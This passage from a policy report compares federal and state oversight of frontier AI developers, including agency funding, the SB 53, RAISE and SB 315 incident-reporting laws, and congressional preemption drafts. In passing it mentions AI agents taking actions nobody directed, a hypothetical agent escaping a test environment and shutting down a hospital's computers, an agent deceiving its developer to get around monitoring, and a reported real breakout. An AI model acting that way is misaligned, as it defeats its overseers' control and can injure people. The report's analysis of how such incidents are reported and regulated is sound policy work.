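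In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it through 2032. That is twice the center's appropriation but less than the administration had requested, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew that amendment and another that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts the center can hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributed the low figure to a House rule that limits what such bills can authorize. Charlie Bullock, who wrote *AI Federalism*, told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do slightly more of its current work, slightly better.

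### Tests that companies may refuse

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. CAISSI can't make a company hand over a model or answer a question, and it can't fine anyone. Its duties also include guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an unusual duty for a body that is supposed to replace regulators.

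The center can test some models without anyone's consent because their developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released this way in June 2026. In July, the center and its British counterpart found in tests that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna, a Democratic congressman, cited the finding in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). The leading American companies, however, do not release the weights of their best models, so the center can examine those models only as far as the companies allow.

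Reporting to the federal government is voluntary too. In October 2026, CAISSI and two other federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. The ninth practice in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is to notify the government. A developer breaks no federal rule by ignoring this guidance, but California law would require it to report some of the same incidents.

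The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. An office without legal powers can therefore be useful if it has enough staff and if companies cooperate, but it can't do much about a company that stops cooperating.

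The federal government has much more power over frontier AI than CAISSI alone does. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, a more drastic step than anything allowed by SB 53, California's frontier law. The center appears to have tested the model in question days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the center's evaluations had little effect on it.

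### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center temporarily and that officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. They still had not named one in November, according to ABC News.

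The center has also become less open. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration reportedly ordered the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for the center to resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*), and Khanna complained in August that reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

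The center seems to have stopped publishing results mainly for American models. ABC News went too far in reporting that it had stopped publishing its research, as NIST has since posted the Kimi K3 findings, material on GLM-5.3, the October guidance and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. But a state regulator would most want the results for American models, since its law applies to the companies that make them. Secrecy can be justified because publishing some details could help attackers, but the administration has also been guarded about its procedures. In November it declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite having reached an agreement in a public records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

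In October the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

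The move could increase the center's capacity, since officials close to the president may get more money and attention, and the center had little influence where it was. But it reduces the center's independence. Critics fear the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. If the center no longer publishes those findings, outsiders would have trouble noticing the changes.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

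The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and, unlike CAISSI, can demand evidence. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

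The number of FTC employees who work on AI is unknown. The agency polices advertising, privacy, fraud and mergers across much of the economy, so its total workforce would be a misleading measure of its AI staff.

If an AI developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can call the claim deceptive. The case is harder if the developer never made the claim, because the FTC would have to show that skipping the tests was unfair, which usually means proving substantial injury to consumers. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek penalties if the company violates it.

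State law can make the FTC's job easier. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans, and the FTC can compare the promises in those plans with what the companies did. If Congress removed the duty to publish, companies could promise less, and the FTC would have fewer statements to enforce.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they apply national and international standards, protect the weights of unreleased models and govern their own use of frontier models. They must also publish reports on each model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The text passed by the California Legislature requires an internal channel for employees to report catastrophic risks anonymously. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

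Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review. An incident report can be brief but must explain why the incident qualifies, describe it and state whether the company was using the model internally. The public can also send reports to the office, and the office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the federal government, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

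These reports give California information that CAISI has no right to demand, but not the ability to check it. The office manages the state's response to earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters. The number of its employees assigned to AI and their budget are unknown. If a developer reported that an agent had escaped a test environment and caused no lasting damage, somebody in the office would need to obtain the logs and understand them to judge whether that was right.

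California's attorney general enforces the law in court, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version would have allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The grounds for a penalty are also narrow. According to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*, the law mostly has developers write their own safety plans, and the attorney general can act if a company fails to publish required documents or breaks its own plan. For example, California can seek a penalty if a company promises to test each model for help with biological weapons and then releases one untested, but skipping the test does not break a plan that never promised it.

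SB 53's maximum fine is small for the companies it covers. If California had a 30% chance of detecting a violation and won the full $1 million, the expected penalty would be $300,000. That is 0.06% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the leading developers take in far more. Several violations, bad publicity or a court fight would add to a company's losses. Still, Congress would remove little financial deterrence by displacing the fines. Losing the incident reports would matter more, because no mandatory federal report would replace them.

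It is unclear whether California has enforced SB 53 in its first year. Starting in January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual report on safety incidents and the attorney general must publish one on reports from employees, both with the details anonymized and combined, according to the law firm ZwillGen. These could show how much information the law has produced, but not necessarily what the state did with it.

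The attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February 2026 that his office was building an AI oversight and accountability program, according to The Criterion AI, a blog. The office was also investigating xAI over sexual images that its Grok chatbot had made of people without their consent, and had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The investigation is evidence that the state is willing to act against a large developer. But it concerns what people did with a product already on the market, so it provides little evidence about whether the state could evaluate a new model's ability to design a weapon.

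### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

New York has also gone further than California by giving the work to a dedicated office. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced an AI oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has long regulated large, well-advised companies, but examining banks does little to prepare its staff to examine AI models. The new office's headcount and budget are unknown.

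Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This could give Illinois a form of inspection without a large staff, because outside auditors would do most of the work. The state would still need people who can recognize a poor audit. Auditors who depend on developers for business may also hesitate to criticize them, a familiar problem in financial auditing. How much staff and money Illinois has assigned to the law is unknown.

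If Congress preempted these laws in early 2027, their rules would have barely begun to operate and their audits would not have started, so neither state could yet show the working oversight that the first premise requires.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

The states' largest enforcement effort against an AI developer relies on general consumer law, not the frontier laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on October 14. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling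 Up at OpenAI* (2026).

Nine states have sued one company, which is good evidence that states are willing to act against AI developers, whatever the courts decide. It also shows that a state can act against a frontier developer without a frontier AI law. Attorneys general can share the work of a lawsuit, so even a state with only one or two lawyers on AI can take part. But the suits concern harm to people who used a product, and they were filed after the alleged injuries. Winning them would require evidence about ChatGPT's design and marketing, rather than the ability to test an unreleased model for catastrophic risks.

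### Comparing the regulators

The table separates people and money assigned to AI from an agency's totals. Unknown entries are not zeros.

| Body | Dedicated AI staff | AI budget | Power to compel information | Power to fine | Actions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Unknown; probably a few dozen | $10 million a year | None | None | Model tests and voluntary guidance |
| FTC | Unknown | Unknown | Subpoenas | Usually only after a company breaks an order | Investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others |
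| California Office of Emergency Services | Unknown | Unknown | Mandatory incident reports and risk summaries | None; the attorney general sues | Unknown; annual reports begin in 2027 |
| California attorney general | Unknown | Unknown | Investigations and lawsuits | Up to $1 million per SB 53 violation, through a court | Investigation of xAI; SB 53 enforcement unknown |
| New York authorities under RAISE | Unknown | Unknown | Mandatory incident reports from 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Registration open; law not yet in force |
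| Illinois authorities under SB 315 | Unknown | Unknown | Incident reports from 2027; independent audits from 2028 | Unknown | Law not yet in force |
| Attorneys general suing OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Evidence obtained through lawsuits | Depends on each state's consumer law | Nine states have sued |

The table doesn't show that the states have more staff or money than the federal government for any function, because it has few figures for the states. California's emergency office could have two people reading incident reports, or 30. CAISI's budget is small compared with its workload and with the budget of its British counterpart, but the premise requires comparing federal resources with the states'.

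If CAISI is the federal agency in question, the states do have more legal power to set rules. California has binding duties written for frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will soon have them, while CAISI can only make recommendations. CAISI probably has more expertise, because a state office would struggle to match its specialists and its ties to national security agencies.

The states and CAISI also differ in the information they can get. The states get more from incident reports, which companies must file, while CAISI gets more from testing, which can reveal a danger before anything goes wrong but requires the company's agreement. A federal statute that ended the reporting requirement and left testing voluntary would remove the only part of this information that developers are legally required to provide. The FTC could subpoena some of it, but only after learning enough to open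 an investigation.

Neither federal nor state regulators are well equipped to inspect AI models. CAISI has staff who could examine a model but can't require developers to give them access, while California has little visible capacity to examine one. Illinois's audits may change that in 2028, so preemption would mainly remove state inspections that don't exist yet.

The states have more power to punish companies than CAISI, which has none. The states and the FTC are more evenly matched. The FTC has subpoena power and a national investigation under way, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offense. The states can seek penalties sooner, though those under SB 53 are low, and nine states have already gone to court.

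Compensation for people injured by AI systems depends more on courts than on agency staff. Neither CAISI nor the FTC runs a program to compensate them, and SB 53 does little for them because only whistleblowers can sue under it. Most victims would get compensation through state injury law, and more than a dozen private suits against OpenAI over alleged harms are pending. A federal statute that displaced only the three frontier laws would not affect those suits, but one that also displaced state injury law would remove a remedy that no federal office, however well staffed, now has the power to replace.

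## What the proposals to preempt state AI laws would remove and supply

Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have proposed at least six ways to override state AI laws. Some would remove state powers and put nothing in their place, while others would copy the state duties into federal law. The proposals can be compared by which state powers they would end, what federal duties would replace them, who would enforce those duties and with what money, and in what order the changes would take effect. The order gets the least attention, but it matters because a state law can end on the day the president signs a bill, whereas a new federal office needs months or years to hire people and write rules.

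### The 2025 moratorium

In July 2025, the Senate removed from a budget bill a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Automated decision systems include the software employers use to screen job applicants, so the moratorium would have reached far beyond frontier developers. It exempted laws that facilitate AI, so a state could have sped up permits for data centers, for example, but not required a safety test.

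The moratorium would have left general laws, such as those against fraud, in place. It would have created no federal safety duties for AI developers, so a federal agency would have had nothing to enforce and needed no funding to do so. The states would have kept mainly the compensation function of the five functions of oversight, through ordinary injury lawsuits.

### The executive order and the White House framework

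President Trump then tried to achieve part of this without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 aimed for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Jung recounts. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force may argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers onerous and to make the states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money.

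Trump's executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they remain in force unless a court agrees with the task force. If a court struck down California's SB 53, the result would resemble the moratorium on a smaller scale, because the state duties would disappear and the order creates no federal duties to replace them.

The threat to withhold money can work sooner than a lawsuit. Tennessee and Missouri have both faced this pressure. If a legislature drops an AI bill to protect its broadband funding, no court decides whether the bill was lawful. States that can afford to lose the money have less to fear, so the threat's effect probably depends little on the quality of a state's law.

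In March 2026 the White House released a framework for the law it wanted Congress to pass. The framework would leave states some authority, according to the law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. States could still enforce general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection, decide how their own agencies use AI, and control where companies build data centers. SB 53 fits none of these categories because it applies only to AI developers.

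The framework would provide the least oversight on frontier safety because it relies on existing industry regulators instead of a new AI regulator. Relying on them makes sense for AI in medical devices or lending, where an agency already knows the industry. But no industry regulator is responsible for checking whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a biological weapon. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, comes closest, but it can't compel a company to do anything.

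### The draft Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious attempt to offer federal duties in exchange for preemption. Sponsors release a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing a bill. In their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan praised the states' work but argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines".

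The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The bar would expire three years after enactment. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and hear injury claims under common law, including product liability claims. That last exception would preserve the kind of injury claim that *Riegel* barred for patients with approved medical devices.

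*Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, divides the affected state laws into two groups. It says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws by making similar duties national. The draft would simply preempt others, such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The office objects that this law binds startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. Voluntary federal standards would replace part of another California law, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video.

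Roll Call pointed out that the draft's text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. A state could no longer enforce its own statute in either case.

#### How far "development" reaches

Commentators disagree about how many other state laws the clause would displace. Some think it covers only the three frontier laws and future laws like them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, would accept that as a fair trade but doubts that courts would read the clause so narrowly. The draft defines development to include choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before deployment whether it meets safety thresholds. No existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so courts would have no close precedent.

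Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does, not only at what it claims to regulate. In the California slaughterhouse case, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling certain meat because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Suppose a state banned the sale of any chatbot whose developer had not tested it for help with biological weapons. Although the ban would apply to sales, a company could comply only by testing the model before selling it, so a court would probably treat the ban as regulating development.

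On that reading, the draft would also displace a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and some of Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions. It might also displace state laws on chatbots and children, because complying with them may require companies to change how they train a model.

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it would preserve the ability of states and parents to protect children, and warned that fifty different state laws could make the United States fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Her claim about children may be right for laws on how companies offer a chatbot to the public, but it is doubtful for laws that require retraining the chatbot.

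The clause would also stop states from passing new laws on development until the three-year bar expired. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turns the current floor "into a federal ceiling". Bullock thinks the loss of future laws matters more than the loss of existing ones, since the three frontier statutes were only meant as a start and states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. This seems to be the strongest objection to the draft, because AI models in 2029 may pose risks that laws written in 2026 don't address.

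#### What companies would have to do

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers would also have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Bullock says these duties closely follow SB 53, in places almost word for word.

Unlike California's SB 53, the federal draft would let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for the documents companies publish. SB 53 lets a company comply with a document that covers the required subjects in vague terms, and Bullock gives xAI's short framework as an example. A good federal rule could therefore yield more information than the state laws do now. However, department staff would have to write the rule and read the documents, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical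 of AI safety concerns.

The draft is weaker on whistleblowers. It would protect employees who report a violation of federal AI law, with double back pay if the company retaliates. But it would not protect an employee who warned about a serious danger that broke no law. California and Illinois also require an internal channel for anonymous reports, which the draft omits.

#### Money and enforcers

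The draft would move CAISSI (called CAISI when the sponsors wrote the draft) out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and put it in charge of the new rules. The draft would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times the center's 2026 budget of about $15 million, and let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers. The center could also pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

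At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, $100 million would pay for about 285 people if the center bought nothing else. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and in the same month a House committee approved a bill that would authorize only a fifth as much. The bar on state laws would apply even if Congress never provided the money.

Bullock nevertheless sees the federal office as a reason to pass something like the draft. He argues that serious AI regulation will eventually have to be federal and that expertise takes years to build, so Congress should start soon. He also thinks Illinois could never match the federal government's ability to run a complex national program. But Congress could fund the office without displacing any state law. Bullock also concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause.

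State attorneys general could ask to receive companies' reports and could enforce the federal rules alongside the US attorney general. Trahan's office said the states would have this role "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". States could still catch violations but would lose the power to decide what counts as one. This would preserve more oversight than the OCC's 2004 rules for national banks, which took both powers from state officials.

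#### Private auditors with a federal license

The draft would leave much of the inspecting to private auditing companies called independent verification organizations. CAISSI would write rules on their methods and conflicts of interest and then license the companies. Within a year of enactment, each large frontier developer would have to hire one. Every six months the auditor would check whether the developer was following its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risks. The developer would have to give the auditor unredacted records, and the auditor would report to CAISSI. CAISSI could order extra audits after an incident and revoke the license of an auditor that did poor work.

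Trahan's office argued that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They could also spare the government from hiring many scarce specialists. Illinois will also require audits from 2028, but its law says only that auditors must be competent and follow accepted practices. Since developers pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient unless someone sets stricter rules. Federal licensing could solve that problem.

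But the draft would also make auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Bullock thinks that under the Illinois law the risk of being sued is the main thing that would discourage a company from hiring a lax auditor. If auditors didn't face that risk, the main deterrent to lax audits would have to be the threat of losing their licenses. Only CAISSI could carry out that threat, and it would first need experts who can tell a careful audit from a careless one, even though private auditors would reduce the number of inspectors it needs.

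The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a different plan that would require models to pass an assessment before release. It warns that this requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", and adds that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

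CAISSI could penalize a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock found no clear power to make the developer fix the weaknesses an auditor found. Trahan's office has indicated that it may be willing to change this and the whistleblower section.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill has changed since, but the full text of the July version shows how the order of events can open a gap in oversight.

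The July bill would displace fewer kinds of state law than the June draft. States could not enforce any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. The Texas ban on AI for child abuse material and California's rule on training data would probably survive because they fall outside these areas. The bill also expressly protects state laws for minors and laws that don't target AI developers.

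The word "new" is an odd choice. A developer could argue that SB 53's duties are new because they go beyond older law, and California could answer that a 2025 statute isn't new in 2027. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which supports the developer's reading. But a court that relies mainly on the text might give the summary little weight.

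The July bill also drops the three-year limit. Its preemption is narrower than the June draft's but permanent, so Congress would have to pass another law to restore the states' authority.

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation called it an improvement on the June draft but objected to the preemption clause and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. California's protection against retaliation might survive preemption, since it isn't among the three areas.

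#### Six months without a place to report

The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would take effect on enactment. Many of the federal duties would start later. If the president had signed the July bill on March 1, 2027, the schedule would have looked like this:

- **March 1, 2027:** The states lose their power to enforce the covered duties. Developers must publish a federal report with each new model from now on.
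- **August 28, 2027:** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must have a channel for incident reports, minimum standards for safety frameworks and rules for licensing auditors.
- **March 1, 2028:** Large developers must have published safety frameworks, registered with the government and hired someone to audit their compliance.
- **A year after the first suitable auditor gets a license:** The largest developers must have hired a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

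For up to 180 days, a developer might not have had to report a serious incident to either the states or the Commerce Department. It would still have had to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers would have had a year before they had to publish safety frameworks, although those that had already published one for California might have left it online.

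Those dates also depend on the Under Secretary meeting the deadlines. The bill authorizes no sum for the office. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. If the office fell behind, the states would remain barred until it caught up. Such a delay is a real possibility, since the FDA took far longer than Congress expected to review high-risk devices after 1976.

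A slow office could also delay state enforcement of the federal rules. Only a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports may sue to enforce those rules. The opt-in process runs under the Under Secretary's regulations, but the bill's wording is only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. A court might let states opt in without the regulations, though a developer would have reason to argue otherwise. Even a state that had sued would have to pause its case if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

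The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state frontier law contains. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days with renewals. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day. This procedure would replace improvised steps such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June 2026. The department would have to justify each order at a hearing and decide within 30 days of a developer's request, which would be hard to do well without technical staff.

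### A serious incident under each set of rules

Suppose a frontier developer has billions of dollars in revenue and trains its models in California. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that an AI agent escaped from a test environment over the weekend and shut down a hospital's computers. Several patients were injured because their treatment was delayed. The engineers have stopped the agent, and nobody is in further danger. The table assumes that each set of rules is fully in force and that the agencies are ready to receive reports.

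| Rules | Who must be told | Deadline | Who can seek a fine for a late report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | March 16 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois | State authorities | 9 a.m. on March 4 | State authorities | In New York, $1 million for a first violation; in both states, $3 million for later ones |
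| June draft | CAISSI, which shares reports with states that opt in | March 16 | US attorney general and state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Department, which shares reports with states that opt in | 9 a.m. on March 4 | US attorney general and states that have opted in | $1 million per violation per day |
| Bare moratorium | Nobody | None | Nobody | None |

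Under present state law, three governments would learn of the escape, with New York and Illinois told by Thursday. The June draft would replace the three reports with one, due 12 days later than those two. A single report would save the company some paperwork. The delay might not matter once the danger had passed, but it would if another developer's agents had the same flaw and a regulator could have warned that developer on Thursday.

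The June draft's daily fine could punish a single late report more heavily. If the company waited until April 15, 30 days past the federal deadline, and somebody noticed and brought a case, the fine could reach $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft's penalties may still be less strict overall. It notes that New York and Illinois allow higher fines for repeat violations, and that the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

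These fines punish the failure to report, not the escape itself. California law and the June draft also allow penalties if the company broke its own safety framework.

Under a bare moratorium, the company could choose to follow the federal guidance of October 2026 and notify the government, but it would break no AI law by staying silent. The hospital and the patients could still sue for their losses. If the agent had copied medical records, general data-breach laws might require notice to the patients. But the hospital would need to discover that an AI agent had caused the shutdown, and the company, though best placed to tell the hospital, would have no AI-specific duty to do so.

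Small changes to the facts change which law would require a report. If thieves had copied the model's weights and nobody had been hurt, the June draft would have required a report, but the state laws generally would not, because they require actual harm in such cases. The state laws, but not the June draft, would have required a report if the agent had deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The July version covers both cases, so it is broader on this point than the June draft or the state laws.

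When Houchin supported the July bill, she said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill would have disclosed the details of such incidents only to officials. The public would have gotten at most what the Under Secretary included in an annual report to Congress, which would have anonymized and combined the incidents. California's annual reports will have the same limit.

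### The Senate draft of September

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering duties well beyond those in the state laws. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, described a draft that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws.

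Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, led the talks with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell which state laws would end, when, or how much money the federal government would get to do the work. They also had not decided who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

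Who tests the models would largely determine what the draft supplied. An official who wants to block a model needs evidence that it is dangerous, and if the developer runs all the tests, the official has only the developer's results to go on. So a duty to prevent catastrophes, though it sounds stronger than a duty to publish a safety plan, could be hard to enforce. California's incident reports are a more modest tool, but they already exist.

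### Three proposals that keep stronger state laws

Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported that by early December the three leading frontier AI proposals in Congress had dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws. The three, none of which is law, are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

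Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they would require of developers. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

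Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. A similar delay in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left a gap in protection. Under the SAFE AI Act, it would mostly postpone an improvement, because the developer in the hospital example would still have to report to New York by Thursday morning. Likewise, if Congress created the regulator but never funded it, the public would still have the protection the states provide, without the added federal protection it had hoped for.

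Federal and state law could still conflict even if stronger state laws are kept. If the federal government approved a model under the MONITOR Act and the model then injured someone, the developer might argue, as Medtronic did in *Riegel*, that a state jury cannot second-guess the approval. The outcome would depend largely on how the final text treats injury lawsuits, since the Supreme Court has blocked some of them even under a statute with a savings clause.

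### After the midterm elections

The November elections made broad preemption less likely in the next Congress. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that would have let them advance the Senate draft. Bills that haven't passed expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

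Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the election results made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it found little sign that the issue of AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while those favoring safety rules did well. A member of Congress thinking about the next election may now see more risk in voting to preempt state safety laws.

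Preemption could still return as part of a compromise. Democrats helped write both the June draft and the Senate draft, so the party does not reject the idea entirely. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and he has asked for a single federal standard since 2025. He could demand preemption in exchange for accepting a strong federal regulator. He can also still use the executive order, and the Justice Department does not need the new Congress's permission to sue a state.

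## Ways to make preemption depend on federal capacity

If Congress trades preemption for a federal AI regulator, it does not have to end state authority immediately. Earlier statutes have delayed preemption until the agency acts, let state officials enforce the federal rules, returned power to the states after a federal failure, and charged the industry for the regulator's work. None of these designs guarantees good oversight, but drafters can learn from their records where problems are likely.

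### Preemption that waits for the agency

The Toxic Substances Control Act governs most industrial chemicals. In 2016 Congress amended it to make the EPA review chemicals already on the market, and tied preemption to the agency's progress on each one. Under the U.S. Code, states generally lose the power to restrict a chemical only when a final EPA rule on it takes effect, or when the EPA formally finds that it poses no unreasonable risk. Even then, preemption covers only the hazards and uses that the EPA considered, and states can still demand information that federal law doesn't already require. According to EDF (2016), an environmental group, about 700 new chemicals enter the market each year, and EPA decisions on them never preempt state restrictions.

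The law also temporarily blocks new state restrictions through what is called pause preemption. Once the EPA publishes the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical, states can't adopt new restrictions on the uses under review, though they can keep enforcing old ones. The pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or when the deadline for the evaluation passes, whichever comes first.

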